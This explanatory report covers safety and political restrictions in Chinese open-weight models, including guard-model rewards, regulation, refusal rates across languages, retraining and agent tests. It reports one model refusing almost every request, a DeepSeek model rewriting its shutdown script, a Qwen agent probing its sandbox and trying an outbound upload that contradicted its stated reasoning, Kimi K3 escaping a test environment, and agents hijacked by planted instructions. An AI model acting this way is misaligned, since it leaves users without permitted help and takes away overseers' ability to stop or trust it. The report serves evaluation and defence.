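The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B received a reward of 1 if its reasoning and answer were both safe and 0 otherwise. In another, a second model scored how helpful each answer was. The reward was capped at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe answer, so safe and helpful answers could score highest. The table shows the results with thinking turned off, on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones.

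| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

Refusing most of these requests is correct, because 90% of them are harmful, but the model had learned to refuse almost everything. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model refused about 2,135 requests, at least 135 of them harmless. With the combined reward, it rarely refused and usually gave a safe answer instead, such as general information without the dangerous details, so a low refusal rate does not prove that a model is unsafe.

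The two judges differ by almost 12 points on the last model, more than many of the reported gaps between languages. The training prompts came from an English dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether the balance between safety and helpfulness carries over to other languages.

### Independent tests of guard models

Outside researchers have compared Qwen's guard model with human judgements in a few languages. Shi and colleagues found that it agreed with reviewers on 95.6% of answers in English and 90.6% in Finnish, the lowest of their ten languages. The results in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) are less even:

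| Language | Qwen's guard, agreement with humans | Google's guard |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 100% | 88% |
| Bengali | 86% | 80% |
| Telugu | 86% | 76% |
| Swahili | 70% | 64% |

Each language had only 50 answers, so the Swahili figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, but even the top of that range is well below the Korean result. The annotators also read Korean translations of all the answers, so some disagreements may come from the translation.

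Requests with local content are harder still. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites research in which guard models built mainly for English were much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages and settings. Qwen3Guard also can't check images because it classifies only text. Given the question about the open handbag, it would receive "How can I take this without anyone noticing?" without the photograph.

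## Political restrictions and how they vary with language

Chinese AI companies have to restrict political content as well as dangerous requests. A question about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square may get a full answer, a refusal, an error message or a paragraph that follows the Chinese government's position. The response depends on the model, the language, and whether the user runs the model themselves or uses the company's service.

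### What Chinese rules require

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the duties they impose. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia.

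China has since made the assessment much more specific. A technical document from 2024 set out how to carry it out, and grew into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Baidu and MiniMax were among the organisations that drafted it. It lists 31 risks, from subversion and harm to the national image to discrimination, copyright violations and unreliable medical information. An appendix of reference methods describes three tests:

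| Test | Smallest question bank | Questions drawn by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The third test limits how much a company can rely on refusals. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, image and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics would fail. The easiest way to pass all three tests is to answer many political questions in line with the official position.

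The standard also applies to training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, and it must filter the sources it does use. The 90% requirement covers the model's output before any further processing, so a company can't meet it just by adding a filter to an unrestricted model.

The question banks must cover every language and medium that the service supports, but their minimum sizes don't grow with the number of languages. If Alibaba offered a service in all 201 of Qwen3.5's languages and divided minimum-size banks evenly among them, each language would get about ten safety questions and two or three that the model should refuse. A company could therefore pass with almost no evidence of how its model behaves in Hausa or Thai.

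Article 17 of the Measures is narrower than Pan and Xu's account, which says that all Chinese models need government approval before release. Asia Growth Partners describe the Measures as covering services for the domestic public, and the standard also applies to companies that provide services. A hospital in Nairobi that runs Qwen on its own computers for its own patients has no duty to register in China, but it still gets whatever restrictions Alibaba trained into the weights. Alibaba also serves Chinese users, so it has a good reason to train one model that meets the rules rather than maintain a separate version for export.

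### Where a restriction can sit

A company can restrict political answers at four points, and only some of the restrictions travel with the downloaded model.

| Place | Travels with the weights? | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | yes | train copies of one model on different text and compare them |
| Post-training | yes | compare the pretrained and post-trained versions |
| System prompt, the hidden instructions that a service adds | no | run the weights with and without the instructions |
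| Filter around the service | no | put the same questions to the service and to the weights |

Filters are the easiest restrictions to recognise. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for some of the 646 sensitive topics sent to DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese. Alibaba's service has a similar error, "data_inspection_failed". These errors come from software around the model, so someone who runs the weights themselves won't see them.

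The weights contain restrictions too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Naseh and colleagues that R1's evasive answers to political questions persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it. A distilled model learns only from R1's outputs, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain its behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies patterns associated with alignment with the Chinese government in the internal vectors of Qwen3 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. This suggests that at least part of the restriction is inside Qwen itself, though it doesn't show whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

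Asking the model about its training is a weaker method. The China Media Project (2026), which researches Chinese media, asked Qwen about China's international reputation and started the model's reasoning with a line about remembering its fine-tuning. Qwen continued with guidelines for answering questions about China. These may resemble what Alibaba trained it to follow, but a model can also generate plausible instructions because the opening line implies that they exist.

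### The US government's tests

The best-known government results come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in persuading customers to choose American models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, in a test of 190 questions with free-form answers. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with 5% of the narratives in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models agreed with 2–3%. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, so DeepSeek's filters can't have affected the result. The test did not include Qwen.

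In its next round, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. For each question, CAISI had a list of official talking points and counted the share that the answer agreed with. Kimi averaged about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so Kimi's 26% is not comparable with the 12% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The round also included Qwen3-Next-80B, but the written findings do not discuss it.

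CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, so the evidence on how the current generation of models answers political questions comes from universities and companies.

### Comparisons of Chinese and other models

Pan and Xu, political scientists at Princeton and Stanford, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They took the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused less than 3% of the time. Qwen was not among the nine, and most of the models date from 2023.

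Besides the refusals, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese completely left out or misstated the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist. A reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this description.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, with a more careful design. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names, so the same request might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented city. The table shows the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

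| Models | China | Another country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek, Doubao | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 22.2 | 22.2 |

The Chinese models refused far more often when the request concerned China, whereas a generally cautious model would refuse all three versions about equally often. They also refused requests to organise people more often than criticism, declining 54% of requests to mobilise people in support of the government and 42% of requests that criticised it without organising anyone. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors removed calls for collective action more consistently than complaints.

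When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 points to about 20. This was partly because the models more often evaded requests instead of refusing them, for example by directing the user to official channels. Evasive answers rose from 2% in English to 23% in Chinese. Counting them as refusals narrows the difference between the two languages but does not remove it.

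The researchers used hosted services for at least some models and counted Alibaba's error messages as refusals, so we can't tell from the results which refusals came from Qwen3.8 Max and which came from the filter around it. The last row of the table covers two open-weight models, but it averages a Chinese model with an American one, and the 15-point gap may be larger for one than the other.

Vals AI, a commercial model evaluator, tested a wider range in October 2026. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes hundreds of questions in English, Spanish, Russian and both forms of written Chinese, with answers scored from −1 to +1 by how closely they followed official positions. It lists 25 models, apparently in order of score, with DeepSeek R1 first and Qwen3.8 Max second. Xiaomi's MiMo is below Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so a model from a Chinese developer does not necessarily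 score high. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and gave details when asked whether China violates human rights.

Most of the recent Chinese models in this test rarely refused to answer. They more often endorsed the official position, which the Chinese standard's limit on refusals would encourage. Ozerov also found that forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially and led more of them to reason about what the tester expected. Free-form answers are therefore better evidence of what users will see.

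The news-rating company NewsGuard tested Qwen and four other Chinese models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The models repeated the claims or failed to correct them 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. The test used too few claims to rank the models.

### Why the answers change with the language

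American models also give different answers in Chinese, although no Chinese regulator assesses them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace much of this to training text. They compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text, with articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed. More than 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese text, shared long passages with those articles. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the material.

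Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by training copies of Meta's Llama 2 13B on different kinds of Chinese documents. A copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web pages had the same effect, but it was weaker.

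The researchers then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that the Chinese answer was more favourable in 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. A test of 37 countries found a similar pattern in those with less press freedom. None of these experiments included Qwen.

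The language of a prompt may also affect a model's answers by indicating who is asking. Ozerov told models they were working for a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, also produced slightly more favourable answers than the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

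Training text and guesses about the user can't explain everything, because the differences between languages were much larger in Chinese models than in American ones. The case for deliberate post-training rests on several other findings:

- Pan and Xu found much smaller differences between Chinese and other models on 30 less sensitive topics, which Chinese users can look up on Baidu. A general difference in data or skill should have affected those topics too.
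- ChatGLM, which its developers released before the Measures took effect, refused far less than the other three Chinese models. It also came out of a university, so the timing may be a coincidence.
- GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, then refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese, according to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026). It had the facts and withheld them.
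- Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.8 Max to classify requests instead of fulfilling them. It told criticism from organising correctly every time, so its refusals of mere criticism don't come from confusing the two.

The most likely explanation is that training text shifts nearly all models' answers in Chinese, and that Chinese developers add restrictions in post-training. How much each contributes to Qwen's answers is unknown. Chinese developers probably also train on more Chinese text than American developers do, which could account for some of the extra difference in their models. Comparing pretrained and post-trained Qwen models on the same questions in both languages would help separate the effects of training text from those of post-training.

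Caution about foreign laws also affects refusals. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up, tested ten models, none of them from Alibaba, on requests for political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% about freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. The findings also reflect poorly on Meta, whose Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and none about Donald Trump.

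Political restrictions are sometimes tighter in English than in Chinese. Willison (2024) noted tests in which Qwen 2 had over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, though some of the Chinese answers lectured the user or repeated nationalist propaganda. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, a later Qwen model answered a question about China's image abroad more fully in Chinese and Danish than in English. That was only one question, but it shows why evaluators should not test in Chinese and assume that other languages are less restricted.

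A small difference between languages can also be misleading. *Model Audit*, an update by Waight's team, covers nine newer models, again without Qwen. For questions about China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable in 59% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if language made no difference. The gap was small because its English answers were already strongly favourable. They used the Chinese government's own term for the political system, "whole-process people's democracy".

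### Pictures

These tests used written questions, so they don't show how Qwen responds to a photograph of the Tiananmen protests or a map that marks Taiwan as a country. Ozerov found that OpenAI's latest image model sometimes added official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China, but that finding is about generating images, not interpreting them.

Outsiders can test Qwen3.8-Max on images only through the hosted service, which includes a filter, so they can't tell whether a restriction comes from the model or the filter. Qwen4-35B-A3B is a better model for this comparison because its open weights include vision.

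### What retraining has achieved

Open weights let outsiders train a model to answer questions that it used to refuse. The model often still has the ability to answer them. In preliminary results from Liu and colleagues, rewording recovered an answer to 74.5% of the political requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. Retraining then mainly has to remove the refusals, at least where pretraining supplied the facts.

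Early attempts to remove the restrictions by retraining looked successful. Willison reports that in an informal check, the Dolphin versions of Qwen 2, retrained by outside developers, did not seem to have significant political restrictions. Ozerov later put Vals AI's questions to several retrained Qwen models and found that some followed official positions less than the originals did, but the original tendency still came through at times. In tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the official framing. The agency works to counter foreign influence, so it has reason to look hard for such cases.

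The results differ partly because refusals are easier to remove than a point of view. Suppose a school in Taipei retrains Qwen as a history tutor and checks that it no longer refuses questions about 1989. The tutor might pass and still describe Taiwan as a Chinese province in a geography exercise. Ozerov found official terms for Taiwan in similar routine tasks. The school would need to compare the original and retrained models in Chinese and English, on everyday work as well as political questions. Someone who knows the history would also need to read the answers for missing facts. The school should also retest whether the model refuses dangerous requests, since even harmless retraining can weaken those refusals.

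## Published safeguards, open weights and behaviour as agents

According to Stan, Alibaba said when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 that it had removed training data aimed at improving attacks on computer systems but kept data for defence, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also said it had added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan reports no test results for either change and does not list the languages the safety training covered.

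Safety training teaches a model to refuse things it may still be able to do. Filtering the training data is meant to make the model less able to do them. This should be harder to undo, because anyone who wants the skill back has to supply the missing material. But attack and defence overlap in computer security, since finding a flaw in order to fix it is also much of an attacker's work. The filter also has to recognise attack material in every language of the training data, and one that works well in English and Chinese could miss a lot of it in Russian.

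Alibaba did publish the weights of the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode's report on that release covers the architecture, licence and software support but mentions no safety measures, so it is unclear whether Alibaba filtered that model's training data in the same way. Alibaba's *Model Governance* page lists safety work at each phase from algorithm design to content generation. It also forbids harmful uses of Qwen, though this does little about users who ignore the ban.

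### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

DeepSeek published a more specific policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will assess hosted services and downloadable weights separately, so approval for one does not carry over to the other.

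In each risk area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models. The comparison puts it in one of three tiers, which 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes as follows:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | pass the applicable safety assessment |
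| L2 | level with or above that model, but below the closed frontier | extra analysis against red lines, strict mitigation, committee approval |
| L3 | level with or above the closed frontier | a documented safety margin short of the red lines, committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The categories come partly from a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

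Because the tiers are relative, a model can move down a tier without changing. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills, the best closed model 80 and DeepSeek's new model 65, which puts the new model in L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

A sensible argument for this is that releasing a model weaker than one already available adds little danger. But the approach also means that one careless release by another company loosens DeepSeek's rules.

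The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and the policy, as 刘 describes it, gives no outsider a veto. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will publish a model card, a summary of the model and its testing, with every general-purpose release, which should at least let outsiders see some of the reasoning.

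刘's account mentions no requirement to test in particular languages. This may matter little for dangerous knowledge, because a user can have a harmful English explanation translated, so an English test catches most of the danger. It matters more for a model's willingness to deceive or resist control. DeepSeek treats that willingness separately from ability, and it could differ between languages just as refusals do.

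Zhipu was also still holding back the weights of GLM 5.4 in late November. Willison quotes its plan to release them "responsibly" later, but without criteria like DeepSeek's, outsiders cannot check what "responsibly" means.

### How outsiders grade the labs

Independent grades are hard to compare because they measure different things. Stanford CRFM's December 2025 index graded disclosure. Besides leaving gaps in what it discloses about its training data, Alibaba scored no points on disclosing who wrote or labelled new data for Qwen3, what instructions they received, or how much they earned and where. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether a Thai speaker judged any of Qwen's Thai answers. But a company can earn the point on working conditions by admitting that it doesn't know them, so one with poor practices can still score well.

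The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies' practice more directly. Its panel of experts judges them in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. In December 2025 the institute gave DeepSeek and Zhipu a D, up from an F that summer, and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+.

Both sets of grades predate DeepSeek's policy and Qwen4-Max's safeguards. A new edition would presumably credit DeepSeek for having a written framework, even if it had not yet stopped or delayed a release. Neither set would help a hospital in Bangkok predict how Qwen behaves in Thai.

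Concordia AI tested the behaviour of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 rather than reviewing its documentation, and published its assessment on 25 November 2026. ChinaTechNews calls the assessment external, but 程 reports that DeepSeek commissioned it. The results were unflattering, which suggests that Concordia had some freedom to publish what it found.

### What a download leaves behind

In one of Concordia's tests, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Because downloaded weights come without those guardrails, DeepSeek's policy requires testing without them before any weights are published.

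The 40% comes from a test designed to provoke this behaviour, so it is not an estimate of how often the model would do it in ordinary use. It also does not show that the model wants to survive. A model that has learned to finish its tasks may remove a shutdown script for the same reason it would fix a broken file path, because either one would stop it from finishing. The reason makes little practical difference to an operator who needs to stop the model.

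Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add a guard model, though guard models are also weaker in many languages. Fine-tuning can weaken the model's own refusals. Suppose a bank in Lagos fine-tunes Qwen on 5,000 customer questions in Yoruba, each with a helpful answer. None of the examples contains a refusal, so every update makes the model more likely to begin with a helpful answer, and nothing in the training preserves its tendency to refuse. The bank had no harmful aim, and its own customer service tests would look fine.

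The nine-language study, which included Qwen3, found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised compliance with harmful requests up to fourfold. A fourfold rise could take a model from 2% to 8% or from 15% to 60%. The effect varies with the test language, so the bank would have to retest its model in English and Hausa as well as Yoruba if customers might use those languages.

People with access to the weights can also remove refusals on purpose, for example by deleting the refusal direction. A developer can't recall a faulty model once people have downloaded it. Users had downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more than three million times by late October 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Alibaba can correct the version on its own servers, but not those copies.

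Open weights also have safety benefits, which may be largest in the languages a developer neglects. A university in Addis Ababa can test Qwen in Amharic without asking Alibaba, and can repeat the test on the same model a year later. It can also train the model to refuse more reliably, as Neuwinger and colleagues did with Llama and Olmo, whereas with a closed model it could only report problems and wait for the developer to fix them.

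These benefits depend on someone doing the work. Publishing weights makes an Amharic safety test possible, but doesn't pay for one.

### The attempted upload to Beijing

Open weights also let Cohere, a Canadian competitor, find a strange fault in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model was running as an agent, with software that let it use tools such as a command line to carry out a task in several steps. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes the test, which took place in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to the internet.

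The test was a Microsoft benchmark for agents that do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. It did something else:

1. It listed the files in a temporary folder.
2. It checked which file-transfer tools the machine had.
3. It read the machine's settings for looking up internet addresses.
4. It tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing.

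The sandbox blocked the upload. Just before these steps, the model had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place, a detail Cornelißen takes from The Register.

Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the same prompt produced a correct rule on a second run. The company calculates that a service with 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts in that time. That figure is very uncertain, because if Cohere saw one attempt in about 100,000 calls, the 95% range for the true rate would be roughly 3 to 560 a week.

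*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere then gave the model the start of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23–36% of the continuations, the model targeted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. After Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. The share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and an Alibaba host was the most common.

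These percentages are much weaker evidence than the original attempt. A model that has to complete a half-written network command will naturally write a network address, so they don't show how often it would start such a command by itself. AI developers and researchers raised objections within hours, according to Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*. Cornelißen lists several:

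- Cohere published only one record of an attempt, and it ends before the result of the upload.
- The 64 addresses that the model generated included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and mere placeholders.
- Nobody ran other companies' models in the same environment for comparison.
- VentureBeat looked for the Beijing storage address and found that it didn't exist, though it may have existed at the time of the test.

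Cohere also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells its own models to governments as an alternative to foreign ones, and in its post it calls on governments to set requirements for where models come from.

AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere couldn't determine whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training, such as data from the model's practice environments. A leftover seems much more likely. If Alibaba trained the model in sandboxes that stored files on Alibaba Cloud, the model could have learned to test the connection and might occasionally do so elsewhere. It tried to send a test string, and there was no sign that it was collecting the user's data.

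But the evidence doesn't rule out a deliberate design, because a hidden function that rarely activates would also pass a second run. Alibaba could help by checking its training environments for the address. It had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

Stan links the emphasis on safety at Qwen4-Max's launch, three weeks later, to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including over this incident. The announced changes would not necessarily prevent a repeat, because removing data about cyberattacks doesn't remove a habit that a model picked up from ordinary file storage during training.

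Companies that use agents need the same protection whichever explanation is right. They should block outgoing connections by default, allow only the addresses a task requires, and log all connection attempts, including blocked ones. The main lesson, in Cohere's words, is that "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary." A monitor that had read only the model's reasoning would have predicted no tool use. Someone who uses the same model for conversation, without tools or network access, does not face this risk.

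### Obeying the wrong person

An agent can also do harm because an outsider instructs it to. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her login codes. The agent receives her request and the email in one sequence of tokens, and has to recognise that it should follow only the request. Security researchers call this attack agent hijacking.

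In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, measured how easily agents built on DeepSeek's models could be hijacked. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and gave away login details.

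"Twelve times as likely" could mean 6% against 0.5%, or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs the actual rates. The result also does not measure loyalty to China, because the malicious instructions came from an attacker and the model failed to tell them apart from its user's. CAISI's evaluation of the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro did not cover security, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek has fixed the problem.

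Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test but did not then try to hack into anything, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026). This may not be a sign of restraint, because the answers to the test were freely available on the internet. American companies' agents had also recently escaped and then attempted hacking, so escaping a test environment is not unique to Chinese models.

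### Why agents need tests in other languages

Hardly anyone has tested how safely agents behave outside English. MAPS, a 2025 benchmark, translated agent tasks, including some that test security, into other languages and found that both performance and security tended to get worse. The published agent results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek and Kimi K3 are not broken down by language.

Chat tests are a poor substitute for testing models as agents. A model with poor Hausa can look safe in a chat test but be dangerous as an agent. If a user writes in Hausa that the agent may read her files but must not delete any, and the agent misses the word for "not", it may delete them, because its poor Hausa does not limit its ability to delete files.

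Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent overlooks a restriction in 1% of its steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39%

At 0.2% per step, it would be under 10%. A gap between languages that looks negligible in single answers can therefore become large over an agent's many steps.

Agents also handle several languages in one task. A travel agent in Nairobi might give instructions in Swahili to a model that reads hotel pages in Thai, reasons in English and sends emails in French. An attacker could write the planted instruction in whichever language the company's filter handles worst, and a human supervisor who reads only Swahili would have trouble noticing it.

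Researchers could measure this with the existing hijacking tests. They would translate the user's request, the planted instruction, or both, and leave everything else alone. For a test in Thai, this gives four versions:

| User's request | Planted instruction | What the version tests |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | the usual test, for comparison |
| Thai | English | whether the agent still puts a Thai request first |
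| English | Thai | whether a foreign-language attack gets past the agent |
| Thai | Thai | how safe the agent is when everything is in Thai |

The researchers would also have to record whether the agent finished the user's task. Otherwise an agent that understood neither the request nor the attack would get a perfect score.
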